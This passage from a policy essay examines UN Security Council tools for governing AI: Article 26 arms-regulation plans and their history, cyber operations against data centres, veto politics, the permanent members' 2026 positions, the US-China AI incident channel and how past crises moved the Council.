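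Katzke and Futerman expect similar attacks but draw the opposite lesson, which is to avoid the race altogether. They think China or Russia might see a limited strike on American data centres as less dangerous than letting the United States finish. Believing that they could contain such a strike would make it more tempting, and if they were wrong it could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, and that clear rules would at least reduce misunderstandings. That is a fair defence of discussing escalation, but it does not make the threats stable.

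Covert sabotage may also achieve little, because developers can restart training from the last saved copy of the model. An attacker would have to corrupt the training without being noticed, or destroy the hardware.

Article 51 would seldom justify destroying a site where a model is being trained, because training is not an armed attack, even if the finished model might one day help with one. The case would be stronger if a government was already using AI to disable another country's power grid and hospitals, since many states accept that a cyberattack can amount to an armed attack if it does damage similar to that of a bombing. A government could also plead necessity, a defence in international law for acts that avert a grave and imminent peril. But necessity cannot excuse aggression, and an unprovoked bombing would probably count as aggression.

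### Could Article 42 cover a cyberattack?

The Council might want to stop a training run without bombing anything. An order to cut a data centre's internet connection would fit Article 41, whose examples include interrupting communications. A cyber operation that made the cooling system fail and burned out the chips looks more like Article 42, although that article refers to action by "air, sea, or land forces" and was drafted in 1945 without cyber operations in mind.

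The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by a group of international experts, takes the view that the Council may authorise cyber operations whether or not they amount to a use of force. It treats an operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional one. This is only the experts' opinion, but it fits the Charter's purpose, since it would be odd if the Council could authorise states to bomb a building but not to shut it down with a cyber operation. In practice the Council could avoid deciding whether an operation is a use of force by acting under Chapter VII as a whole and authorising "all necessary measures, including cyber operations".

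The publicity of a resolution is a greater obstacle. Attackers usually need to find a way into a network long before they use it, and the owner of a secret project who read the resolution would disconnect the site and look for intruders. The most secure data centres may have no outside connection at all. Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges, reached isolated computers on portable drives. It also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere but did them little harm.

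Attacking the data centre's electricity supply would be easier, but it could also black out nearby homes and hospitals. The Council should therefore limit any authorisation to equipment that serves only the data centre, and require the attackers to tell inspectors exactly what they disabled.

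## Article 26 and plans for regulating armaments

The Security Council can also propose limits on weapons without accusing or threatening anyone. Article 26 of the Charter makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to member states. The Council worked on such plans for a few years after the Second World War but never finished one.

### What the article asks for

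Article 26 makes the Security Council responsible for formulating plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments" and submitting them to the members of the United Nations. The aim is to keep the peace with the "least diversion" of the world's people and money into weapons. The Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, is to help the Council draw up the plans.

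Article 26 is in Chapter V of the Charter, which sets up the Council, not in Chapter VII. The Council therefore does not have to find a threat to the peace before it starts work, so its members would not have to argue over whether AI development can be one.

A plan under Article 26 does not bind any state by itself. Each government may refuse it, and those that accept would normally do so by joining a treaty. Adding the word "decides" would not make a plan binding, because Article 26 only lets the Council submit plans to states. The Council would need to use Chapter VII to impose the same limits. A permanent member could also veto a plan, though not a debate about one.

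### Deadlock among the generals

In February 1946 the Council gave the Military Staff Committee its first task, studying the forces that members would lend the UN under Article 43. The committee reported on 30 April 1947, and United Nations' *Article 43* reproduces the competing texts. All five delegations agreed that the permanent members should supply most of the troops at first. Four wanted each permanent member to make a "comparable" contribution, so that one could send mainly ships and another mainly infantry. The Soviet Union wanted contributions of equal size and composition, unless the Council allowed an exception.

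The Soviet Union had an enormous army but a weak navy and few long-range bombers, so its rule would have limited American ships and aircraft to a number that Moscow could match. The Council dropped the subject in July 1947. A year later the committee reported that it could make no further progress. It still meets, but it has never helped to write a plan under Article 26.

UN Security Council's *18 (1947). Resolution of 13 February 1947* (1947) had meanwhile set up another body to work on arms reduction, the Commission for Conventional Armaments, and given it three months to produce proposals. The resolution passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. Almost five months later, the Council had only the commission's programme of work to approve. The Soviet Union wanted immediate cuts, while the United States wanted a working system of collective security first. Soviet delegates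 walked out in 1950 over who should represent China, and the Council dissolved the commission in 1952, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* (2008).

### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly created a separate commission for atomic weapons, the UN Atomic Energy Commission, in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946. Its members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada, and it answered to the Council on security matters.

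On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium and its most dangerous atomic plants, and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Punishment for violations would be certain, and Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He reasoned that a government able to veto its own punishment would have little to fear from cheating, and that its partners, knowing this, would never disarm.

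The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then discuss controls. Under Baruch's stages, the United States would have kept its bombs while foreign inspectors surveyed Soviet mines and factories. It would also have kept its knowledge of how to build bombs, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop trying to learn how.

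Gromyko defended the veto as the foundation of the UN, which depended on the great powers acting together. The Soviet government also had a practical reason to keep it, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the Council, and without a veto that majority could have punished the Soviet Union under rules written largely in Washington. In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed an international control body that would still have been subject to the veto, because it was to be set up "within the framework of the Security Council", according to a UN General Assembly document.

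Baruch was right that a ban without inspection would have been worthless, especially as Stalin was already building a bomb in secret. But his demand that no country be able to veto its own punishment gained him little. Dean Acheson, who had led the American study behind the plan, thought punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rule. The demand also gave Moscow a respectable reason to refuse the whole plan.

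In December 1946 the commission endorsed the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the Council's approval of the commission's reports in June 1948. The commission adjourned indefinitely in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test.

### Costa Rica's debate in 2008

After that, governments negotiated arms control outside the Council. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the phrase "least diversion for armaments" in its preamble, but it came out of Geneva talks led by the United States and the Soviet Union. Disarmament campaigners kept reminding the Council of its unfinished work. In a briefing republished as PeaceLink's *Article 26*, Ray Acheson of the campaign group Reaching Critical Will pointed out that the Council's 1992 statement called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat and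 told states to meet their arms control obligations, but did not mention the Council's own obligations.

Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, made the one serious attempt to revive Article 26 in November 2008, when it was an elected member of the Council and held the presidency. The world had spent about 1.3 trillion dollars on its armed forces the year before. Costa Rica's ambassador argued in *Letter dated 10 November 2008 from the Permanent Representative of Costa Rica* (Urbina, 2008) that the Cold War no longer excused the Council's inaction. He suggested that neighbouring countries could agree on levels of military spending, with the Council and regional organisations guaranteeing compliance.

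President Óscar Arias, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, chaired the debate on 19 November. Before the meeting, Security Council Report wrote that the permanent members seemed to want to leave disarmament mainly to the General Assembly and keep the Council from intruding, the opposite of what is often heard on other issues. It suggested that the permanent members might want to keep their freedom of action and perhaps protect their arms exports. Some non-aligned members also seemed hesitant, since their movement usually prefers forums where every state has a seat. The Tico Times, a Costa Rican newspaper, quoted Urbina's explanation of the permanent members' resistance: "Each one has interests."

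The Council ended the debate with a presidential statement. According to UNODA's *Thematic Debate on strengthening collective security through general regulation and reduction*, members agreed that regulating and reducing armaments, "as appropriate", was one of the most important measures for promoting peace. In 1947 the Council had used almost the same words, without "as appropriate", and had then created a commission with a deadline, but it created no such body in 2008.

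### Recent appeals on AI

Since 2023, several speakers have asked the Council for something close to an Article 26 plan. In December 2024, Guterres urged it to help establish international guardrails for AI (UN Geneva, *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*, 2024). At the September 2025 debate, South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister called for formal controls on military AI (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025).

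Such appeals tend to rely on the Council's general responsibility for peace under Article 24. The joint statement by Slovenia and three other members in December 2025 did so, and took no position on how to govern AI, according to the Stimson Center. Article 24 is the safer basis for a discussion because it covers every danger from AI. But Article 26 makes the Council responsible for formulating plans to regulate armaments, so a member that invoked it could ask when the Council intended to produce them.

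Conventional arms control may offer the Council an easier route to addressing AI. Gill (2026), in *Examining the Security Council's Use of Conventional Arms Control*, recommends that members hold open debates on conventional arms control as a separate subject, and suggests that these could lead to a resolution or a working group. He also expects drones to force the UN to rethink how it monitors ceasefires. A working group on drones would soon have to discuss the software that flies them.

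### Is AI an armament?

The Charter does not define "armaments". Security Council Report stresses that the Charter is neutral between technologies, but this does little to show that Article 26 covers advanced AI, because the article applies to a particular kind of object.

Some military AI is clearly an armament, such as a drone that selects and attacks targets without a person's decision. According to Klare, Pakistan's defence minister told the Council in 2025 that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. Software that recommends targets to an officer is a slightly harder case, but armies buy it as part of a weapons system, and a plan could treat it that way.

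In 1948 the Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon with effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb. An AI system built to destroy power grids might one day meet that definition. But the definition covers only weapons, and a general-purpose model that drafts contracts and writes software is not a weapon in any ordinary sense.

The best argument for including such models is that regulating a weapon can require control over civilian industry. Baruch's proposal covered uranium mines and power reactors because nobody could have controlled the bomb without controlling them too. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants for the same reason. A system for regulating AI-enabled weapons might likewise need to cover data centres and general-purpose models that armed forces could use.

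This argument would bring a company's model into the plan because an army might adopt it, not because the model might escape its operators' control. A plan to prevent loss of control would have no weapon to regulate unless "armaments" meant anything sufficiently dangerous. That reading would do less harm here than in a binding order, since governments are free to reject a plan, but it would give any reluctant Council member an easy legal objection.

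### The General Assembly's parallel power

Article 11 of the Charter allows the General Assembly to consider "the principles governing disarmament and the regulation of armaments" and to make recommendations on them to states, the Council or both. The Charter leaves plans to the Council, but the Assembly has done most of the UN's work on both principles and plans since 1952. No state can veto the Assembly's resolutions, but the Assembly cannot oblige the main military powers to take part.

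The Assembly has done much more than the Council on military AI. It adopted a resolution in December 2024 and two more in its following session, one of which asked the Secretary-General to organise a three-day meeting on the opportunities and risks. The United States and Russia opposed both of the later resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that talks on autonomous weapons, long centred on Geneva, spread to New York in 2025.

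The Assembly discusses civilian AI separately, in a global dialogue on AI governance. Klare notes that the dialogue's opening meeting in September 2025 did not address military questions. A frontier model that a company sells to both hospitals and armies therefore falls partly under each process. The Council could consider both uses together. One way would be an Article 26 plan, if its members accepted the wider reading of "armaments".

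### What a plan on AI could contain

An elected member that wanted to follow Costa Rica's example with something more definite could propose this:

> "*Recalling* its responsibility under Article 26 of the Charter, *decides* to establish a commission to prepare, within twelve months, a plan for regulating the military use of AI, including the computing power and general-purpose models on which that use depends, for submission to all Members of the United Nations."

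The commission should include states that have large AI or chip industries but no seat on the Council, just as the Atomic Energy Commission included Canada. The Military Staff Committee could play a small part. In 1947 the Council left the drafting to a new commission, which could suggest studies for the Committee to carry out.

The plan could begin with nuclear weapons. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them, so the commission could start from language both countries have accepted. The plan could then set conditions for autonomous weapons, such as a legal review before use and a named commander responsible for each attack.

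States could also declare how much computing power their armed forces use. This would suit Article 26 especially well, because its stated aim is to limit how much of the world's resources goes into weapons. If declarations were voluntary, many states would probably not make them. Only 66 states reported to the UN's register of conventional arms in 2007, according to Security Council Report. The plan would work better if it required participating states to make declarations and gave inspectors a way to check the largest data centres.

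The order of these steps would matter as much as their content. If the United States offered to limit its most advanced military AI only after China had admitted inspectors, Beijing could repeat Gromyko's objection almost word for word. Each stage should require both countries to make concessions at the same time. The drafters should keep the Council's voting rules as they are. To punish violations, the parties could instead agree on penalties they would apply themselves, such as ending chip sales to a violator, and refer the worst cases to the Council.

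Compared with an ordinary treaty conference, the Council could offer a small drafting group, a deadline and the great powers' involvement from the start. Governments would still have to sign and ratify any resulting treaty, so it would have no faster route into force. The permanent members would also have shaped the plan, and states that had no part in drafting it might prefer to start again in the General Assembly.

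### A dead letter?

The case for calling Article 26 a dead letter is that it has long gone unused and that it is hard to describe a situation in which it would determine whether an effort to limit military AI succeeded. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could present a joint draft in any forum, as Washington and Moscow did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they disagreed, either could veto a plan under Article 26.

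Defenders of Article 26 can reply that it is still law and requires very little. A government that would never let the Council call its AI industry a threat to the peace might agree to discuss a plan it could later refuse. The article also gives elected members a respectable way to raise AI in the Council. Costa Rica got all fifteen Council members to speak in public about a duty that the Council had neglected for decades. If a member did the same for AI, the United States and Russia would find it awkward to say that the subject belonged to the Assembly, because they opposed the Assembly's own texts.

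The sceptics are right to expect little from a debate under Article 26, since the 2008 debate is the best evidence available and it produced one hedged sentence. But holding a debate takes little effort, and the legal basis is sound for autonomous weapons and nuclear command, though weak for frontier models in civilian hands. A sponsor who tried to cover all three at once would probably spend the debate arguing about the meaning of "armaments".

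## How the veto and the great powers' positions limit AI action

Article 26 would let the Council discuss limits on AI without accusing anyone, but it imposes no obligations. Any permanent member can veto binding measures. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and either government can veto measures against itself or its companies. Britain, France and Russia could also use their vetoes to protect any project they favoured.

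### Why a great power may vote on its own case

A party to a dispute must abstain under Chapter VI but not under Chapter VII because of an agreement Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin reached at the Yalta conference in February 1945. They decided that a great power should not be able to veto a recommendation for settling its own dispute, but should be able to veto sanctions or force against itself. They expected that any attempt to coerce a great power would start another world war.

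Smaller states, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto at the 1945 San Francisco conference. Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the Charter as he told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would have torn up the Charter too. The veto survived, and any of the five permanent members can block its reform because Article 108 requires all of them to ratify Charter amendments.

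The duty to abstain would help little with AI even under Chapter VI. If Brazil accused the United States of failing to stop an American company's AI agents from damaging Brazilian hospitals, the United States ought to abstain on a draft resolution to set up an inquiry. But governments avoid the duty by calling a matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, and nobody can make them abstain. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway's representative said that Russia should have abstained in the spirit of the Charter, but the veto stood.

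### What the permanent members said in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Council presidency that month, convened ministers to discuss frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio told them that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The three company heads who spoke asked for international rules of some kind. The five governments with vetoes disagreed with one another much more than these speakers did.

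The United States was the most opposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. A year earlier, he had told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to Klare. The administration prefers partnerships among free-market economies, which a State Department official promoted in June 2026, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). These statements are aimed at international institutions and at limits on American developers, and do not rule out a US vote to restrain terrorists or a hostile government.

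Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a bigger voice for developing countries. Fu called for firm action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. But he also defended every state's right to choose its own AI products and encouraged open-source development, positions China could cite against a ban on publishing model weights. He condemned "small circles" that force countries to take sides, which China could cite against an American-led chip embargo.

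Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Consensus is a higher bar than the Charter sets for a resolution.

France and Britain supported common rules. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write them within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads' warnings that "we cannot ignore them because they are right", according to Borenstein and Peltz. But Miliband wanted a single set of global standards to come from the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Neither country has cast a veto since December 1989, so they are unlikely to block an AI resolution.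 However, they cannot adopt one on their own.

The American position has changed most since the Council's first AI meeting in July 2023. At that meeting the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, while China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The current administration seems very unlikely to sponsor the same text. China has changed its position less, but it now has an alternative to the Council in the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai.

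### The elected members' votes

If the United States, China and Russia all abstained on a draft resolution, France and Britain would need seven of the ten elected members to pass it. In 2027 they could probably count on Austria, Latvia and Portugal, which already apply the European Union's AI law and would lose little from similar global rules. They would need four more votes from Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kyrgyzstan, Liberia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe.

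None of those seven countries has a leading AI developer, so most would want access to the technology as well as protection from it. Some also have particular interests. Bahrain has been under drone attack, Congo supplies much of the world's cobalt, a mineral that technology companies compete for, and Kyrgyzstan is a military ally of Russia. A draft that offered help with cyber defence or access to safe models would win more support from this group than one that only imposed duties.

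Elected members have tried to keep AI on the Council's agenda. Slovenia initiated the joint statement of December 2025 just as its term ended, the Stimson Center notes. A new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to UN News. The group may help elected members, who serve only two years, learn the subject, but it cannot adopt anything.

### The US-China arrangement on AI incidents

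The most promising sign of agreement in 2026 came from outside the Council. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi accepted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The New York talks did not cover US controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

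ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese announcements of the deal. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government's version was almost identical but kept the term "AI", which Trump dislikes.

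Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement contains no commitment to slow AI development, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

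The AI announcements do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether either government would have to report any AI agent that broke into a foreign company, or only one that nobody could stop. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precise, with each promising to notify the other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

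The channel could still make a Council vote easier. If Washington had already told Beijing about a runaway system, the two governments would be less likely to argue over whether it existed. They might instead settle the matter privately and leave the other thirteen members uninformed, but superpowers have sometimes brought their agreements to the Council. In June 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had largely settled the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, they joined Britain in sponsoring a resolution that welcomed promises to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty threatened with nuclear weapons.

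Suspicion between the United States and China may prevent anything similar on AI. ChinaTechNews reports that in September, before the summit, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help America. A draft that visibly imposed the same limits on both countries would ease some of each government's concern that restraint would benefit the other.

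### Guterres's call for a framework

On 24 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council's members to work towards "a multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to Xinhua. The framework would include common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for companies. The previous day he had called on countries to develop such a framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

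Guterres wanted governments to build this through the General Assembly's dialogue on AI governance and the UN's scientific panel. He gave the Council a narrower task, a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and did not ask it to legislate. He has no vote in the Council, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves the one-year deadline to his successor. The speech is most useful to elected members, who can quote it when they propose their own text.

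### What the midterms could change

The Democratic victory in the November 2026 midterm elections will not by itself change the American vote in the Council, because the president decides how the ambassador votes and Trump's term runs until January 2029. From January 2027, the new Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the congressional agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Internal company records released through hearings or subpoenas could give the Council evidence about dangerous projects that it cannot collect itself.

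Congress could also pass AI laws. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If the law required American developers to test and secure their models, they would have a commercial reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules, and the administration might then support a Council resolution imposing those rules. Congress could also amend the UN Participation Act so that a president could enforce a Council limit on AI training domestically.

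### Which tools could pass

The table gives rough judgements of each tool's chances in the Council in 2027, assuming no AI disaster.

| Tool | Probable supporters | Main obstacle | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement on AI misuse and incident reporting | All fifteen members | American objections to any hint of global governance | Good |
| Non-binding principles on terrorists' use of AI | All fifteen members | Disputes over who counts as a terrorist | Good |
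| Binding duties limited to AI-assisted biological weapons | All five permanent members and most elected ones | Mistrust over inspections and access to technology | Fair |
| Binding duties on testing, securing and publishing models | France, Britain and European elected members | The United States on regulation, China on open models | Poor |
| Article 26 plan for military AI | France, Britain and most elected members | The United States and Russia | Poor |
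| Embargo on a middle power's secret project | The United States, Britain and France | China and Russia, after the dispute over Iran | Poor |
| Listing of chip brokers | Supporters of an existing embargo | No embargo yet; any member can object | Poor |
| Compulsory inspection of data centres | France, Britain and the target's neighbours | Fear of spying and of setting a precedent | Poor |
| Force against a data centre | The target's rivals | China and Russia | Very poor |
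| Worldwide limits on training | France, Britain and some elected members | The United States and China | Very poor, unless both have already agreed |

A narrow resolution on biological weapons has the best chance of creating new legal duties because each of the three reluctant powers could defend it at home. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. China supported action against terrorist misuse of AI in its speech to the Council. Russia could argue that a text modelled on Resolution 1540 would leave each state to write its own laws. Amodei asked for little more than this as a first step, though the resolution would not address loss of control over AI.

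The embargo's prospects depend heavily on the target. China is itself subject to American chip controls and would not want to give them the Council's approval. It might be more willing to support an embargo on a hostile neighbour's project, or on one that had already harmed Chinese companies. Agreement to use force would be much harder to get. In March 2011 China and Russia abstained on a resolution that authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and they have complained ever since that NATO used it to help overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

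### Rules that spare the permanent members

The United States and China might find it easiest to agree on Council resolutions that impose duties on other states. The legal scholar José Alvarez criticised this use of the Council in *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (2003). A dominant state that wants new rules by treaty must bargain with each party and usually accept the same duties. If it works through the Council, it needs eight other votes and no veto from another permanent member, the rules bind every UN member at once, and it can veto later attempts to change them. Alvarez counted the post-2001 counter-terrorism resolutions among his examples.

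The clearest case of an exemption for the powerful came in 2002. The United States had not joined the International Criminal Court and did not want it to try American peacekeepers. On 30 June, the day before the court's founding treaty took effect, the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia to press its demand. On 12 July the Council gave way and unanimously adopted resolution 1422 under Chapter VII. The Council asked the court, for twelve months, not to investigate or prosecute personnel from states that had not joined the court over UN operations. Canada, which was not on the Council, objected that nobody had identified a threat to the peace that would justify using Chapter VII.

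The Council renewed the exemption in 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In June 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States dropped its request for another renewal because it could not get nine votes. Elected members helped to end the exemption by withholding their votes, after the permanent members had twice allowed it to pass.

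An AI version might read:

> "*Decides* that the limits in paragraphs 2 to 6 apply to all States except those in which a developer completed a training run above the threshold before 1 January 2027."

An exemption limited to the leading AI states would spare the United States and China but would probably bind Russia, and perhaps Britain and France, all of which have vetoes. An exemption wide enough to pass would therefore have to cover all five permanent members because of their status, including Russia, whose AI industry is comparatively weak, while restricting Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates.

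Supporters could point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets the same five countries keep nuclear weapons and has still helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Fewer frontier projects would mean fewer places where thieves could steal model weights and fewer governments cutting corners to catch up. This argument is serious for theft and misuse but much weaker for loss of control, because the most capable systems are in the exempt countries, and every incident that alarmed the Council in 2026 involved a model from an American company.

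The unfairness would also make the rules harder to enforce. States joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by choice and received promises of peaceful technology and eventual disarmament in return. The AI clause would bind them without their consent or any such promises, and a government could expect sympathy at home for evading it. The sponsors could reduce the problem by accepting some of the burden themselves. In December 1967, when non-nuclear states complained that inspections would put only their industries at a disadvantage, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspectors. The United States and China could open some of their commercial data centres to inspection on similar terms. An expiry date would also give elected members the leverage they had in 2004.

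### Routes around a veto

The best-known way around a veto is *Uniting for Peace*, a General Assembly resolution of November 1950. The Council had authorised the defence of South Korea that June while the Soviet Union was boycotting it, but once the Soviet Union returned in August, further action would face a veto. The United States persuaded the Assembly to declare that it could take up a threat to the peace when a veto stopped the Council from acting. Any nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto it.

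The Assembly can then recommend sanctions, and it can recommend force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. In May 1951 it recommended that states stop shipping arms, oil and other strategic goods to the People's Republic of China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. That is a precedent for recommending a chip embargo, but not against a permanent member, because the rival government in Taiwan held China's Council seat until 1971. Most of the countries that complied were American allies with their own reasons to do so.

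Such a recommendation is not binding. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed a Council resolution on Ukraine, 141 states voted in an emergency session to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not. A recommendation also lacks the priority over trade agreements that Article 103 of the UN Charter gives to binding Council decisions. An embargo on the United States would be harder still because the leading chip designer is American.

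Since April 2022 the Assembly has also had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. Liechtenstein proposed the rule, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. A government that vetoed an inquiry into a runaway AI system would face a public debate in front of the states the system had harmed. But the Assembly cannot reverse the veto, and sponsors usually withdraw or weaken a draft once a permanent member threatens to block it, in which case no debate follows.

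Governments can also act as a coalition without a UN vote. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could cut off a middle power from most advanced chips within weeks. They could not make China stop selling its own chips, and they would have no legal authority to force an inspection or bomb a site. Coalitions built around shared principles have even less power. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed France's Paris Call of 9 November 2026, but the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

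## How crises have moved the Council, and what an AI crisis might do

A shock can change what governments will accept. On the morning of 11 September 2001, only four states had ratified a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism. Seventeen days later, the Security Council adopted resolution 1373, which made much of the treaty's content binding on every state. An AI disaster might similarly lead the United States and China to accept rules they now oppose, but the Council has reacted to some disasters slowly or weakly.

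### From shock to resolution

The table shows the number of days from each shock to the Council's response. For the two epidemics, the count starts when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. No single event prompted resolution 1540, so its count starts with the speech in which President Bush proposed it.

| Starting point | Resolution | Days | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
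| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | 660, 2 August 1990 | 0 | 14–0, Yemen not taking part | Binding demand to withdraw |
| Same | 661, 6 August 1990 | 4 | 13–0, two abstentions | Binding trade embargo |
| 9/11 attacks, 11 September 2001 | 1368, 12 September 2001 | 1 | Unanimous | Condemnation |
| Same | 1373, 28 September 2001 | 17 | Unanimous | Binding duties on all states |
| North Korea's nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718, 14 October 2006 | 5 | Unanimous | Binding sanctions |
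| Ghouta chemical attack in Syria, 21 August 2013 | 2118, 27 September 2013 | 37 | Unanimous | Binding disarmament plan |
| Ebola emergency, 8 August 2014 | 2177, 18 September 2014 | 41 | Unanimous | Appeals for help |
| COVID-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | 2532, 1 July 2020 | 153 | Unanimous | Demand for a ceasefire, without enforcement |
| Bush's proposal, 23 September 2003 | 1540, 28 April 2004 | 218 | Unanimous | Binding duties on all states |

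The Council adopted resolution 660 about half a day after Iraqi troops crossed the border, and imposed the embargo four days later. After 9/11, it met at noon the next day and finished in 42 minutes, according to the United Nations (2001). Its members broke with tradition and stood to vote. But resolution 1368, which they adopted at that meeting, created no new legal duties. The Council imposed those 16 days later.

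### What the fast cases had in common

The Council acted fastest when governments agreed on who was to blame, or at least on a common enemy. Iraq's army was in Kuwait, and North Korea had announced its test. Nobody had proved who planned 9/11 when the Council met the next day, but all five permanent members regarded international terrorism as an enemy. Russia, for example, was fighting separatists in Chechnya, and China feared militants in Xinjiang.

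The Council can sometimes act without agreeing on a culprit. Russia blamed Syrian rebels for the sarin attack at Ghouta, while Western governments blamed the Syrian army. The Council condemned the attack in Resolution 2118 without saying who had carried it out. It could do this because Syria's chemical weapons could be removed without settling who was responsible.

None of the successful resolutions was directed at a permanent member. When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the culprit was obvious, a draft was ready and the United States was pressing for a vote. Eleven members voted in favour the next day, but Russia vetoed the text. A permanent member that protects another state can also cause long delays. Resolution 2118 came 37 days after the Ghouta attack, and 24 of those days passed before Russia and the United States agreed on a plan.

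Drafters also had earlier texts to work from. The embargo on Iraq resembled the one the Council had imposed on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, and resolution 1373 drew on the treaty against terrorist financing. In October 2006 the Council could build on its July resolution about North Korea's missiles. The drafters of resolution 1540 could borrow its general form from resolution 1373, but no attack forced governments to conclude their negotiations.

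A leading power, usually the United States, also pushed for action. Rwanda shows what can happen when no leading power does. The genocide began on 7 April 1994, and its organisers were not hard to identify. On 21 April the Council cut the UN peacekeeping force there. It did not impose an arms embargo until 17 May, 40 days after the killing began. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia the previous October and did not want another African mission.

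There are few cases, and the causes overlap because a leading power is more likely to press for action when the culprit is already its enemy. The only essential condition is that no permanent member opposes action. Having a draft ready mostly saves time once governments want to act.

### The wrong culprit in Madrid

Within hours of the Madrid train bombings on 11 March 2004, the Council adopted resolution 1530, which wrongly blamed the Basque group ETA. The Council relied on the account of the Spanish government, which had blamed ETA in public and faced a general election three days later. Spain, then an elected member, wanted ETA named in the text. Some other members had doubts but did not want to refuse a country that had just been attacked. That same day, Spanish police found a van containing detonators and a recording of verses from the Quran. The Council never corrected the resolution.

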